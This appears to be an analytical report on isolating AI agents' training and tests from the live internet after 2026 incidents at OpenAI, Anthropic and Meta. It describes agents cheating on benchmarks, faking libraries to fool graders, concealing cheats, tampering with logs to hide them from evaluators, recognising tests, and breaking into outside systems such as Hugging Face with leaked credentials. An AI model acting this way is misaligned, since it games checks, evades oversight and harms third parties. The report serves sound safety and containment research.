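A reference solution can also pass tests that would reject other correct answers. So whenever Dan and colleagues changed a task's instructions, they had a second engineer solve it from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or its solution. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last two automated audits had flagged. That is roughly ten working weeks for one person, which a large lab could easily spare for one benchmark but perhaps not for every task in its RL training.

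The number of tasks with some defect can be a poor estimate of *b*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but OpenAI notes that frontier models had reached 80.3%. Weak tests make some tasks easier by accepting incomplete work. Overly strict tests reject correct solutions that differ from the original fix, but an agent that has copied or memorised that fix will still pass. Open access can therefore hide a broken task by letting agents find and copy the fix.

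ExploitGym can't be checked this way, because nobody has a working attack for many of its tasks. A lab could instead report two scores, one for all 898 tasks and one for only those that some model has solved. The true success rate on solvable tasks should lie between them, provided no task counts as solved because a model cheated.

### Bundling what the task needs

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents in its evaluations used the internet most often to install software packages. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but it lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit listed websites because those agents also had legitimate reasons to consult documentation.

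Bundling the packages with the task removes the need for a connection. It would also have prevented failures like those on Terminal-Bench, where outside resources changed after the designers built the tasks. A package service can leak answers too, as CAISI found when agents installed newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. The safest bundle therefore contains only versions from before the fix.

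A missing package can inflate a score. Dan and colleagues observed that some agents, unable to download a library, built a fake version of it outside the code they would submit. Their submissions passed when the grader ran in the agent's own sandbox and failed when it ran in a clean copy. A lab that closes the network should therefore also grade in a clean copy, which adds some machine time to each rollout but little work for researchers.

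A lab can also close the network only while the agent is working. Dan and colleagues leave it open during set-up and reopen it for grading, because 32 of their tasks download something then. This keeps most of the convenience of an open environment, but the agent's code still runs during grading, so a lab testing a dangerous model may not want to allow network access at that point.

Some tasks can't be bundled for offline use because part of what they test is whether an agent can find current information. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues against a blanket network ban for these tasks and recommends recording the time of the test and every source the agent retrieved. A cached copy of the web might be enough for some of these tasks.

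### Letting the agent report a broken task

No check will catch every broken task, so it helps to give agents a legitimate way to respond when they find one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. When agents could stop and flag the task for a human, the rates fell to 9% and 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

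It also slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks, and the reduction could be larger on very hard tasks. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a vulnerability was not exploitable, and Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. A lab trying to measure the most a model can do can't accept every report that a task is unsolvable. It could have a person or a second agent check the flagged tasks and rerun the solvable ones.

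Evaluators can also ask the agent for a report once it has finished. In one set of experiments in *Truthgate* (2026), two Claude models given impossible coding tasks mentioned none of their 52 cheats when nobody asked for a final report. When the researchers asked for one, an AI judge could identify every cheat. Asking worked less well in AISI's hacking tests, where models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The *Truthgate* tasks were small, and the request explicitly invited the agent to disclose anything the reader should know, which may explain the difference. Asking for a report is an easy way to find suspect tasks, but a report that mentions no problems is weak evidence that there were none.

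### Running the same tasks under two settings

A lab can measure how isolation changes a score by running the same model on the same tasks in an open and a sealed environment. The open score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's true success rate and *c* is the share of its failures that it turns into passes by looking up the answer. The sealed score is (1 − *b*)*p*, where *b* is the share of tasks that isolation breaks. The gap between them, *bp* + *c*(1 − *p*), therefore combines ability that isolation hides with inflation that it removes. If *p* is 50%, *b* is 5% and *c* is 10%, the lab would measure 55% in the open environment and 47.5% in the sealed one. Of that 7.5-point gap, 5 points are inflation and 2.5 points are hidden ability.

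Two scores can't determine three unknowns, so someone has to read the transcripts of tasks whose result changed, which is much less work than reading every transcript. If an agent passed only in the open environment, the transcript should show whether it downloaded a solution or a library it legitimately needed. Dan and colleagues cite a rival repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, so a reviewer would read those 201 cases.

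Comparing scores with and without isolation requires repeated runs, because scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs. At 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a four-point drop could still be chance. Averaging ten runs in each setting reduces that standard deviation to about 0.7 but takes ten times as much computing power.

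Comparing isolated and open runs is hardest for the models that labs most want to contain, because the open run would give an unreleased frontier model live internet access. A lab could use an older model instead, but the result might not carry over to the new one. Scores in Jain's two settings differed by less than one point for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and by 14 points for Opus 4.8. A safer option is to compare two sealed environments, one bare and one well stocked with packages and documents, which would reveal many of the tasks that fail because of isolation.

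## Whether offline tests predict behaviour in the real world

A lab can accurately measure how its model performs in a sealed sandbox and still be wrong about how it will perform on live websites, in a real company's network or when customers use it. If the sealing causes that error, containment deprives the lab of information as well as time. But tests also differ from the real world in many ways unrelated to the sealed network, and those differences would remain if the model had internet access.

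### What the cached web keeps and loses

OpenAI's offline web gives models real pages over an artificial connection. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that models use this offline web to practise searching, browsing and operating a computer. According to the Chinese site ifeng's coverage of OpenAI's announcement, the company kept web tasks because training without them would no longer resemble the work that the models do later.

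An agent can practise most of web research on saved pages. It still has to choose search terms, decide which results to open, notice when two sources disagree and combine what it finds. But the search engine differs from those on the live web, and an agent that trains for months on one index may learn habits that suit that index and work less well elsewhere.

A saved web page can't respond to the agent as the live site would, such as by checking a password or processing a form. Prices and news stay as they were on the day of the copy, so an agent can't learn to check whether they have changed. Live sites also block automated visitors, load slowly and show different content in different countries.

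Missing pages matter more for long tasks. If a task needs ten pages and the collection has a 95% chance of holding each one, independently of the others, all ten will be there about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If the chance is 99% per page, all ten will be there about 90% of the time. A lab can avoid the problem by using only tasks whose pages it has already saved, but then the agent never faces a question that its sources can't answer, and such questions are common on the live web.

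Simulated sites inside the sealed network can restore some of this. Huxiu mentions WebArena, an older test environment made of self-contained sites, as a precedent for OpenAI's offline web. What an agent can practise offline therefore depends partly on how many sites engineers are willing to build and maintain.

### Benchmarks with a fixed collection of pages

Academic researchers had their own reasons for moving web tests offline. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find and depend on several connected pieces of evidence. Agents normally look for the answers with a live search service. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) argues that these services change over time and their workings are hidden, so comparisons between agents may be unfair, and nobody can tell how much of a good score is due to the search engine. It replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents.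 Human checkers confirmed that some of these contain the evidence for the answers. Others are "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

The collection holds 100,195 documents for 830 questions, or about 121 per question. This is tiny compared with the web, so an agent has far fewer wrong documents to sort through, although the hard negatives partly offset this.

Newer versions show that the problem of size, at least, can be solved. *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, uses a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as the earlier one. That version's designers adapted the questions by splitting each one into steps of reasoning and keeping it only if an automatic check, an independent agent and human reviewers confirmed that the documents supported every step. *CORE* also uses 232 questions that agents answer from a copy of Wikipedia dated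 1 November 2023. Their designers checked them against Wikipedia evidence, so the copy's age doesn't harm the score, but the test also can't show whether an agent would notice outdated information.

Test scores can still be noisy when the collection of documents is fixed. *CAFE* (2026), which trains search agents with feedback on their attempts, reports that a small model scored 4.4% on BrowseComp-Plus before training, 6.8% before the last stage and 7.7% after it. The last stage's gain is about seven of the 830 questions, which chance could explain even though changes in the web can't.

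### Benchmarks on live sites

Online-Mind2Web instead uses live websites, with 300 tasks across 136 sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks when people judged the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models on it with two harnesses, and the best combination, GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness, reached 42.3%. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform, but the experiments still help show what makes live tests difficult.

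One difficulty is separating the model's effect from the harness's. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks with the Browser-Use harness and 36.7% with SeeAct. The difference is ten tasks, which could be chance, but the Browser-Use run cost $1,577 and the SeeAct run $246. If a study moved an agent from saved pages to live ones and also changed its harness, readers couldn't tell which change had affected the score.

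Live tests also take a lot of labour. *SkillWeaver* (2025), which has agents explore a site and build reusable skills, set out to use Online-Mind2Web because real sites are more complex than simulated ones. Exploring all 136 sites would have cost too much, and its browser software couldn't reach some of them, so it used 57 tasks on four sites. People graded every attempt. A lab that stays offline gives up realism but avoids much of this work.

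### The same agents offline and online

*WebCanvas* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison of offline and live tests. It adapted 542 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web pages, to the live web. Its best agent, based on GPT-4-turbo, completed 23.1% of them. Models that did well on the static version didn't necessarily do well on the live one, so a lab relying on an offline ranking could choose the wrong model. Results also varied with the location the agent appeared to connect from.

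This warning applies to recorded tests in general, and it probably overstates the problem with OpenAI's approach. Mind2Web's static test compares each of the agent's actions with a recording of what a person did next. On a live site, the agent must complete the whole task and recover from its own mistakes. An agent that picks the right action nine times in ten, and never recovers from a mistake, fails about 65% of ten-action tasks. OpenAI's cached web lets an agent search, follow links and go back, so it can also test whole tasks, as long as they only involve finding and reading information.

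Two years later, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) tested agents on the offline benchmark BrowseComp-Plus and on live-web benchmarks such as xbench-DeepSearch. Those tests can show whether a technique helps in both settings, but not how many points an agent loses by going online, because the questions are different.

None of these studies measures what a frontier model loses by *training* on saved pages. A gap between two test scores wouldn't show this, because an agent trained offline might adapt to live sites within a few attempts, or it might lack skills that take months of practice. To find out, a lab would have to train two copies of a model, one offline and one with live access, and test both on the live web.

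OpenAI has ruled out the live copy for frontier models. Running the test would also carry some risk. According to coverage of OpenAI's announcement, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website during testing in July and changed its database. A lab could use a weaker model and restrict the live copy to reading, but then it would learn nothing about logins and forms, where the cached web is likely to do worst.

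The experiment would also have to be large. If both copies completed about 40% of the live tasks, a lab would need roughly 1,500 tasks per copy for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, assuming the two sets of results were independent. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks. Giving both copies the same tasks would reduce the number needed, though probably not to 300.

### A simulated company network

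It is also unclear how realistic hacking tests are, and the stakes are higher. The UK's AISI builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, that an agent has to break into without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

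AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network uses many of the practices security experts recommend to companies.

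| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before.

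The model succeeded in all twelve runs against Zero Energy, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed in at least 78% of further attempts on that network. This is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same company.

AISI had also switched off the models' hacking safeguards, and it says that the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model extra access. The error hardly affects the result if the model could have gained that access itself in an hour. But if getting that far was the hardest part, the test shows only that the model can finish an attack that someone else has begun.

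### What Zero Energy implies about real attacks

The missing security team could matter a lot. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and defenders have a 2% chance of catching the attacker at each step. The attacker then gets through undetected 52% of the time (0.98^32). If the chance of detection is 5% per step, that falls to 19%. AISI has said that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Without a penalty for alerts, a model may also act less stealthily in the range than a real attacker would.

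Detection only helps if someone responds in time. In July, OpenAI raised its decisive alert about eight days after its agents started breaking into Hugging Face. Defenders that slow would not have stopped even GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which took less than two days. Many real companies also have weaker defences than Zero Energy, which experts designed carefully. The simulation is therefore harder than some real targets and easier than others, and it can't be used to tell which kind is more common.

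Tests on real products show a smaller improvement between the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require finding new weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. When the test is a single network, a model that improves from just below the skill required to just above it seems to have changed completely. Targets of varying difficulty would show the improvement more accurately.

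The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that attacks of this kind are possible outside a simulation. But in that attack, many agents pooled their work over several days, whereas AISI reports on single attempts at one network. The agents could also use the public internet, where they found login credentials that others had left exposed. A sealed range has no exposed credentials unless its designers put them there.

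Isolation accounts for only the last of these differences between the range and a real attack. AISI could place a security team, or software that imitates one, inside a sealed network. Leaving defenders out makes a test simpler and easier to repeat, and the same test run with internet access would still have no defenders.

Realistic ranges are expensive mainly because of the work of building them. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs came to about $2,000 of model usage. The five months of design and construction must have cost far more, and the range lost much of its value as a measure of progress the first time AISI used it on the new models. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, they grow about 2.6-fold in the five months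 it takes to build such a range, so designers have to plan for models much more capable than the ones they have when they start.

### Misbehaviour under a production harness

Zero Energy measures capability, because AISI told the models to break in. Propensity is whether a model would attack a system without being asked to, and test conditions can change measurements of it by a factor of a hundred.

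OpenAI has described its comparison of research and product set-ups on ExploitGym in two ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models can compromise outside systems over 100 times less often with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* repeats this figure, but another passage attributes a drop to below 1% of the baseline to the harness and prompt of Codex, the company's coding product. These may be two experiments or two accounts of the same one. In both versions the rate "can drop" by that much, so a hundredfold reduction could be the best case rather than the average.

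Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, whereas research models usually get a lighter, generic prompt. OpenAI changed the harness at the same time, so it's unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the instructions. If a few sentences of instructions produced most of it, a lab could add them to many of its research runs with almost no downside. It would still have to leave them out of some capability tests, where a cautious agent might not try everything it can.

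The published figure is also only a ratio. If 20% of rollouts under the research prompt compromised an outside system, up to 0.2% would do so under the production prompt. A lab would need about 1,500 production rollouts with no compromises to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.2%. If the research rate was 1%, the threshold would be 0.01%, and the lab would need about 30,000. The ratio may differ on tasks other than ExploitGym.

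Even so, a bare research set-up can easily overstate how much a model will misbehave after release. Customers use models that run with production instructions, and OpenAI says its other customer safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym responses as unsafe. The company also let some agents in those tests reason for far longer than its products allow, and misbehaviour was more common with longer reasoning. Applying the July rate directly to ChatGPT would assume several conditions that customers seldom meet all at once.

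For decisions about containment, though, the bare set-up is the right one to measure, because labs run it on their own machines and its use had real consequences for Hugging Face. A lab that designed its sandboxes around the production rate would make them too weak. The research rate is less suitable for release decisions, where relying on it might lead a lab to hold back a model that was fit for customers.

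A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If 1% of a lab's 10,000 research rollouts go wrong, it has 100 bad rollouts, the same number as when 0.01% of a million customer sessions go wrong. A hundredfold improvement may therefore not be enough for a widely used product, although the real rate should be even lower because most customers don't ask for working attacks on software.

Ordinary work can also reveal problems that tests miss, as happened when OpenAI's staff used the long-running model. Artificial tests can therefore show more or less misbehaviour than real use would, depending on whether they contain the conditions that lead to it.

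### How a test can reveal itself

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A sealed environment offers many clues, which may include broken links, failed requests to well-known sites, and web pages that all stop at the same date. Other clues would remain even with a live connection. A company whose employees never send an email looks fake, and a task that ends with capturing a "flag" resembles the hacking competitions that a model has read about in training.

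The usual worry is that a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of rollouts when it recognises the test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of its tests, the lab measures a misbehaviour rate of 6%. If its successor recognises 80% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls by 40%, to 3.6%, even though only the model's ability to recognise tests has improved.

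This makes comparisons between models less reliable than they look. In September, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Comparing models in simulations avoids some of the uncertainty about absolute rates, but it assumes that all the models were equally likely to treat the simulation as real. If Astra detected simulations more often and attacked more readily when it did, part of the increase would not carry over to real work. If it behaves better when it detects a simulation, the true increase is larger than the measured one.

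In July, awareness of the evaluation seems to have made behaviour worse. OpenAI describes a pattern it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons explicitly about how its training or evaluation works in order to maximise its reward. After the agents reached the internet, some read ExploitGym's paper and code and learned that the public version of the benchmark checks whether an agent used the intended vulnerability, as well as whether it has the flag. Most agents already had the correct flag by then but thought it wouldn't be enough, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding it.

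The agents misunderstood the test. OpenAI's grader never checked which vulnerability an agent had used, so the extra hacking could not raise their scores. The episode shows that a model can know it is being tested, misunderstand the test, and do real damage as a result. It also means that *r* can be higher than *u*, in which case the model would behave better in ordinary use than its test results suggest.

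Some of the misbehaviour only makes sense when there is a grader. OpenAI found that agents sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, apparently to hide their cheating from the automated evaluator. The attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors saw, and it found little evidence that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. A customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet has no automated grader to fool, but software companies run automatic tests on new code. A model that learned in training to satisfy a checker may treat checks like these the same way, so this behaviour could well carry over to real work.

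Excerpts that OpenAI published from the agents' reasoning show that at least some of them knew the target was real. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and called this "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Others saw what was going on and declined to take part. The excerpts therefore don't support the general explanation that the agents took everything they touched for part of the exercise.

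### Isolation and artificial tasks

Failed connections and missing pages in a sealed network are clues to the agent that it is in a test. Isolation partly offsets this by keeping the agent from looking up the test, which the agents in July did when they found ExploitGym's paper and code. If a lab opened its network to make a test feel more natural, its agents could learn much more about how it graded them.

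To find out what isolation contributes, a lab has to vary the network and the task separately. Four combinations are possible:

| | Sealed network | Live internet |
|---|---|---|
| Task written for a test | Zero Energy, BrowseComp-Plus | Online-Mind2Web, AISI's July hacking evaluation |
| Task taken from real work | Replays of earlier sessions | Monitored use by staff or customers |

As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 6% of sealed test tasks, 5% of live test tasks, 2% of sealed real tasks and 1% of live real tasks. Isolation adds one percentage point, and the artificial task adds four. A lab that compared only its sealed tests with live real tasks from customers would see a five-point gap and might blame all of it on containment.

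The published evidence covers only parts of such a comparison. Some agents misbehaved in AISI's July evaluation even though it had a live connection, but there is no sealed version to show what isolation would have changed. OpenAI's production-harness experiment kept the same benchmark but changed the instructions and the software around the model. It found a hundredfold difference in misbehaviour, which is far larger than any effect of isolation in the web studies, but those studies measured success at tasks.

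A lab can make its tests more realistic in many ways without opening the network. It can use the production harness, fill a simulated company with emails and routine activity, write tasks that resemble customers' requests, and put defenders in its cyber ranges. It can also replay sessions from real use, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. This work takes engineering time, but a lab would need to do most of it for live tests too.

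A sealed test can't reproduce the full variety of the live internet, with its leaked passwords, unfamiliar services and strangers who answer messages. A lab can copy only the parts it thinks of. The agents in July got as far as they did partly by using things nobody at OpenAI had thought of, so a simulation built in June would probably have left those things out.

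## What the labs have said and decided

Until 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let some of their agents reach live web pages during training or tests. In October 2026, each company ended this access for a large part of its research, weeks after an OpenAI engineer publicly explained why doing so would be hard.

### Warnings before the July incident

OpenAI based its old rules on a balance between security and usefulness that reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. A larger threat would require a different balance, and signs of one had appeared since May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident. Late that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. In June, the staff on call let a suspicious run continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the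 shared package mirror. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later.

Staff handled each event separately and did not change the general policy. They may have been reluctant to lose research time, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the messages between agents were. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If that is right, OpenAI could have improved safety considerably in June, while losing very little research speed, by passing on what one of its teams already knew.

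### What changed OpenAI's policy

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from its research sandboxes. On 25 July it also stopped all training and inference with the research model that had driven most of the attack, and with every model derived from it. It kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically restart even lower-risk hacking tests. By August the company had relaxed the block to allow connections to a list of approved destinations, and access to live web pages for some work. On 23 October it announced that frontier training would have no live internet access.

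IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI based its October decision on the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet infrastructure security. OpenAI can work on its own alignment and monitoring, but internet security is mostly up to other people, and it is poor enough that an agent that tries a few systems will probably find one it can get into. KSL reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If OpenAI intends to wait for all three areas to improve, the offline rule could last a long time.

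OpenAI's first permanent rules after the July incident still allowed some live access. It imposed the ban only after the September incident, which it considered less serious, so the July incident doesn't fully explain the decision. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, points out that the September model was running in a sandbox meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI therefore already had the right rule for that run but failed to enforce it. A general ban is easier to enforce because engineers no longer have to maintain exceptions for particular jobs, and any outside connection is by definition a fault.

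The models' abilities were another reason to tighten containment, and for Astra they may have been reason enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level since April 2025, so the company would have had to tighten Astra's environment even without the Hugging Face incident. The framework doesn't specify how strict those safeguards must be. Apart from hacking skill, the models' persistence was also a reason. In July OpenAI wrote that earlier models tended to stop when they met a barrier, whereas its long-running model often kept trying. A model that makes 500 attempts may get past a barrier that would stop one that gives up after the first refusal.

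Feasibility is the hardest of the explanations to assess. OpenAI had a web cache before July, but it was too small for frontier training. The company describes the larger collection it needed under the heading "Building an offline world". It resumed training on 1 October and announced the policy three weeks later, when it already knew that offline runs worked. But it plans to keep the ban only until its safeguards improve. It would have no reason to lift the ban if offline training were just as good, so this plan suggests that OpenAI thinks it is giving something up.

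The incidents probably account for most of the change, since OpenAI tightened its general rules twice, each time within weeks of an incident. In early July, it had simply patched the fault and carried on. It did not do so again because its models were becoming more capable. The offline collection then let it adopt a strict rule without stopping its training.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of live access

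On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models, running without their usual hacking safeguards, gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the test instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. An agent that believes this has less reason to hold back when it finds what looks like a company's server. Checking that test instructions are true takes far less time than most containment measures.

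The company also searched its records for other cases. The September assessment involved scanning about 481 million transcripts. One person reading a transcript a minute without a break would need about 915 years for that, so software had to do nearly all of it. Even then the follow-up takes time. If the software flagged one transcript in 100,000 and a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would come to about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. (Both rates are invented.)

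On 9 October Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it considered them much less severe than the earlier incidents.

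Even so, these milder cases led to the broader restriction. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), which appears to be a Ukrainian translation of TechCrunch's report of 9 October. The agents involved had been looking for resources online, and one of them sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. A lab can lock down hacking tests alone if the trouble arises there, but when it arises in ordinary web searches, the lab has to restrict almost everything that uses the web. The model in OpenAI's September incident was also working on a search task, which may be why that incident led to a broader rule than the more serious July incident did.

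According to the same account, Anthropic found these problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July. The company conceded that alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Offline evaluations measure those same skills worst, so Anthropic loses realism where it most needs evidence.

Anthropic plans to restore internet access once it is confident that it can control its agents. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) gives a stricter condition, that Anthropic can guarantee control. No lab can guarantee how an agent will behave on millions of unfamiliar sites, so live evaluations might never resume under that condition. The press accounts of the decision give no measurable threshold, date, or estimate of the research time lost.

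The condition is also awkward to meet. The best evidence that agents behave well on the live web would come from watching them there, which Anthropic has stopped doing in evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour occurred in both tests and internal use, but that the cut in web access applies to internal evaluations. If employees can still let Claude browse, their use may provide some of this evidence, but part of the risk also remains.

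| | Anthropic, 9 October | OpenAI, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All internal evaluations | Frontier training |
| Stated reason | Not yet confident of controlling its agents | Limits of alignment, monitoring and internet security |
| Condition for restoring access | Confidence in that control | Better safeguards |

OpenAI's ban probably takes more work to carry out, since training needs far more varied material than testing does. Anthropic's ban may do more harm to validity, because labs use evaluations to find out what their models can do.

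### How outside testers treat internet access

AISI made the opposite choice in its July hacking evaluation and deliberately left the internet open. In those tests, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation on the live internet. Anthropic had three very similar cases that summer, but they came from a connection that nobody had intended, and better containment would have prevented them.

An institute that runs a few hundred tests can accept a risk that would be unreasonable for a lab. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. A lab that ran 30,000 rollouts under the same conditions could expect roughly 2,500 such cases, and it could not have a person watch each run. The rate would differ for another model or task, and on most tasks it should be far lower.

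CAISI runs coding tests offline and allows limited internet access for hacking tests. This seems a sensible default for other testers, because it accepts the risk of a connection only when a test needs one.

METR has mostly acted as an investigator in these events. Its agreement with Anthropic on the July incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, whereas METR and Redwood Research had only six days on OpenAI's premises. The agreement lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for earlier warnings like those OpenAI missed in May and June.

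Within about a month, agents at three leading labs and a government institute acted on outside systems. One of the labs was Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 altered a real website in July. With this many organizations involved, it is hard to blame the problem on carelessness at one company.

### Whether a lab that slows alone loses ground

The usual argument against strict containment is that rivals won't wait. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of it when he doubted that full isolation would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. Its strength depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose a lab leads its closest rival by 60 days and both would otherwise improve at the same speed. If containment slows the leader by 5%, it loses about 18 days a year and stays ahead for more than three years, which a lab could accept without much fear. A 20% slowdown would be a serious commercial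 decision, because the leader would lose 73 days a year and its lead would be gone in about ten months.

Any lab can also argue that it is unusually careful, and that the world would be less safe if it fell behind because a less careful company would then build the most advanced models. But the labs can't all be the most careful, and the events of 2026 give outsiders little reason to take either OpenAI's or Anthropic's word that it is.

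The argument also assumes that rivals don't slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both now talk about "pacing" and have signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They have released some models to selected partners first, slowed other releases and paused some training, but in Axios' words "neither is stopping". If both labs slow down equally, neither loses ground to the other, though both may lose ground to a third company that didn't sign.

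Such an arrangement is hard to enforce because a lab can't see whether a competitor's sandboxes have live internet access, though it can tell when a competitor delays a product. A company could announce an offline policy and quietly make exceptions for its most important runs. Outside inspectors could check this without seeing much of the research, because they would only need to examine the network's configuration and traffic records.

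A rival lab should need less time than OpenAI did to build a new environment, though it will still have to do its own engineering. OpenAI's technical report describes the failures in its old environment and the principles of the new one, so a rival that reads it can avoid several of the mistakes. OpenAI also sent its security fixes to public software projects.

### Delays to safety research

Containment delays safety work as well as capability work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which limited the delay but did not remove it. The disruption to hacking tests was greater. OpenAI switched off ExploitGym in July, just as it needed to decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level. In August, it could not rule out that Astra had.

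A lab can get stuck if it switches off its most informative test. Without that test, it has to assume the worst about a new model and apply the strictest rules, which make the test harder to run. To get out, the lab has to build at least one environment secure enough for its most dangerous evaluation before it worries about convenience anywhere else.

Much safety research doesn't need live access or the latest model. The smaller runs that OpenAI carried out while its largest one was on hold were partly safety research, and OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. During the pause, OpenAI held back scaling for safety research, which had previously had to keep up with the scaling schedule. Safety researchers may have benefited overall, even if some of their experiments were on hold for weeks.

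After the incidents, which included a break-in at another company, OpenAI reviewed millions of past rollouts to find out where the agents' behaviour came from. It says the review made its detectors better at recognising similar behaviour. But the review used old transcripts, so OpenAI could have done it at any time without giving an agent access to anything.

### Whether failures cost more than prevention

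The slowdown from containment looks smaller next to the failures it prevents. Suppose a serious failure stops research for two weeks. Containment that slows all work by 2% takes up about seven days a year, so it saves as much research time as it uses if it prevents one such failure about every two years. At 5%, it takes up about 18 days a year and has to prevent one about every nine months.

OpenAI had two failures in less than three months in 2026, so even the 5% slowdown would have been worth it that year if it had prevented both. But the September failure came after weeks of hardening OpenAI's environments, and barriers will reduce failures without eliminating them. If a 5% slowdown prevents only half of a lab's failures, it is worth it only if the lab would otherwise have at least one every four or five months.

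This calculation leaves out other organisations' losses, which don't appear in OpenAI's research schedule. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and the organisations that OpenAI notified had to work out what OpenAI's agents had done.

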